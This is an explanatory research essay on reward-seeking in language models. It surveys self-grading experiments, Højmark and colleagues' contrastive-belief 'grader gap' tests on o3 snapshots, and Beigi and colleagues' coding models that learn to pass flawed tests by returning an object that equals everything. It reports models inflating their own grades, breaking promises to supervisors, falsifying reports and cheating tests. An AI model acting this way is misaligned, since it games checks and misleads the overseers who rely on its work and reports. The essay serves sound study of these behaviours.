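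With Selfgrade rewards on summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. The low external score more likely reflects a reward that didn't depend on summary quality than a model abandoning its task to tamper. The grade came after the answer and was the whole reward, so a good summary graded 1 received the same reward as a bad one graded 1. The model could therefore keep doing the task well without losing reward, and Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

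This setup also makes exploration as easy as possible, because models already give high grades some of the time and training could reinforce them from the first rounds. Turner's account and the dominance lemma predict grade inflation here equally firmly, and neither requires the model to have any concept of reward. The experiment shows that models learn to control the signal when they can do so by outputting a single word.

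The algorithm rewarded each round separately, so a grade could affect later rewards only through the updates, and the discount factor played no part. The set-up therefore could not show whether a model would give up reward now to secure the signal for later, which is the decision that γᵈ > r̄ describes.

A less direct version of the same experiment ended quite differently. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rated each of its answers from 0 to 9, and the rating became the answer's reward. The rating itself earned reward only for being a valid number, so training favoured answers that the model would rate highly, without directly favouring generous ratings.

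Zhong trained the same starting model 60 times and got 60 different outcomes. Small early differences seem to have determined which answers training reinforced. Some models claimed human-like feelings, others wrote strings of hyphenated words, and others opened their answers by announcing that they deserved full marks. Only the last of these behaviors looks like wireheading. Zhong calls it a toy project with most design choices untested, but it shows that models that control their own reward need not reach one predictable end state.

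### Setting the grader against the developer

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to observe the switch that separates the two views. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a model that earns high reward by habit doesn't count.

To test this, the researchers had to change what a model believes about its grader. They trained the model further on invented articles, papers and textbooks that treat the desired belief as fact, a method called synthetic document finetuning. Stating the belief in the prompt would have been unreliable, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested.

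One belief on its own would prove little. If a model reads that graders reward a certain coding style and starts to use it, it may have concluded that users like the style too, or the documents may just have brought it to mind. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader wants feature f and the developer wants its opposite, and the other learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account, defines the measure as

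grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the developer wants f)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the developer has −100, and one that ignores both has 0. Familiarity with the feature doesn't affect the gap, because both sets of documents mention it.

The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

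| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late model broke its promise before it saw any of the documents. The model apparently behaved all along as if graders reward finishing. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports, gave a similar pattern.

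The gap also tended to grow during training when averaged over 14 coding tests with harmless features, such as the choice of quotation marks, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and an invented EU law, stayed comparatively flat, so training hadn't simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

The measure also gave the expected results on models whose dispositions the researchers knew. When they trained a model to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, the largest gap on short Python tasks always favoured whichever party it had been trained to flatter. In an open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

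This is much better evidence for reward-seeking than rising grades are. The documents changed what the late model believed about the grader, and the model changed its behaviour to match without being rewarded for it. A fixed set of habits does not explain that. Some of the model's written reasoning was also explicit about seeking reward. When a prompt asked for a random odd number but included a stray note about a grader that rewards even ones, the model decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4.

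What the model pursues is less clear. The grader in these documents has preferences, and a model could defer to it as the best authority on what counts as a good answer. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim, such as not being modified. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first more likely for current models. The tests didn't give the model a way to take over the grader in either case, so they measure how far the model follows the signal but not whether it would seize control of the signal.

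The trend may also depend on the training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. One failed replication on another model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it rules out the claim that all such training makes a model reward-seeking.

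### From a lucky exploit to a deliberate one

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied how a model learns about its grader. They trained coding models on a flawed set of tests that a program could pass by cheating in three ways, such as returning an object that compares as equal to everything. They used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether a program worked.

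In the main results, the share of flawed tests passed rose to 0.86. The share of complete tests passed peaked at 0.49 around step 100, then fell to 0.12 as the model came to cheat on about 65% of problems. Questions put to the model during training showed that it first got better at telling whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the solution would pass the flawed tests, and then at explaining how to exploit the difference. All three improvements came before cheating became frequent.

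The model's responses to one sorting problem show the change. At step 20 it sorted the list. At step 40 it returned the object that equals everything and judged this correct. At step 80 it wasn't sure, and at step 140 it wrote that it was not solving the problem but that the tests would accept the answer. The exploit at step 40 fits Turner's description of reward strengthening a behaviour regardless of what the agent thinks of it. By step 140 the model was submitting the answer because the tests would accept it.

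Beigi and colleagues found further evidence by changing the grader partway through. When they blocked some exploits, the models moved to those that remained. When they rewarded real correctness instead, the models cheated less but could still describe the flawed tests' weaknesses, and they soon cheated again when those tests came back. However, an honest programmer can also predict a grader. Learning to pass the flawed tests is gaming in the earlier terminology, because those tests were still the source of reward and the models left the reward program itself intact.

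### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait is any property of a model's behaviour, such as reasoning about the grader. These measurements could help show which features of training affect whether a model becomes reward-seeking, and would let researchers test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

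One such argument is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, a hypothesis that *Physics of RL* explores with a toy model. In this model, reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still become dominant if the training tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold fall in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

A simpler calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training runs for 1,000 steps, and each step multiplies a strategy's weight by e^(0.01 × reward). A habit that suits one type of task earns a reward of 1 on that type and gets no training on the others. The strategy of working out what the grader rewards starts with a thousandth of the weight of each habit. It earns only 0.9, because it takes effort, but it works on every type of task.

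| Types of task | Growth of each habit | Growth of grader-reasoning | Final weight of a habit relative to grader-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e¹⁰ = 22,026 | e⁹ = 8,103 | 2,718 to 1 |
| 4 | e²·⁵ = 12.2 | 8,103 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | e¹ = 2.7 | 8,103 | 0.34 to 1 |

If the agent trains on only one type of task, its habit for that task strengthens faster than its reasoning about the grader. If training is split across ten types, each habit gets only a tenth of the training, and reasoning about the grader becomes stronger than any of them. On this account, narrow training should produce habits like the trash-grabbing pattern in Turner's robot. Turner's argument fits less well for a language model trained on thousands of different tasks.

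But honest work, meaning doing what the user intends, is also a general strategy, so it has the same advantage in the calculation. Suppose it also earns 0.9 whenever the grader is accurate, and starts with 100 times the weight of grader-reasoning. With a perfect grader, it keeps that lead. If the grader wrongly gives honest work nothing on one task in ten, honest work averages 0.81, and grader-reasoning catches up after about 5,100 steps. Variety therefore explains why a general strategy wins, but whether that strategy is reward-seeking depends on errors in the grading. The o3 and Olmo results could differ because of variety, because of grading errors, or because grader-reasoning was rarer in Olmo to begin with.

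The calculation contains no discount factor and cannot be used to infer one. According to Redwood Research, the classic reward-seeker wants high reward in the current episode. An agent that also counted reward from all later episodes, discounted by γ, would, unlike the classic reward-seeker, gain by securing the reward signal and collecting from it indefinitely. If each answer gets a single grade and has no effect on later tasks, the two agents give the same answers and earn the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other.
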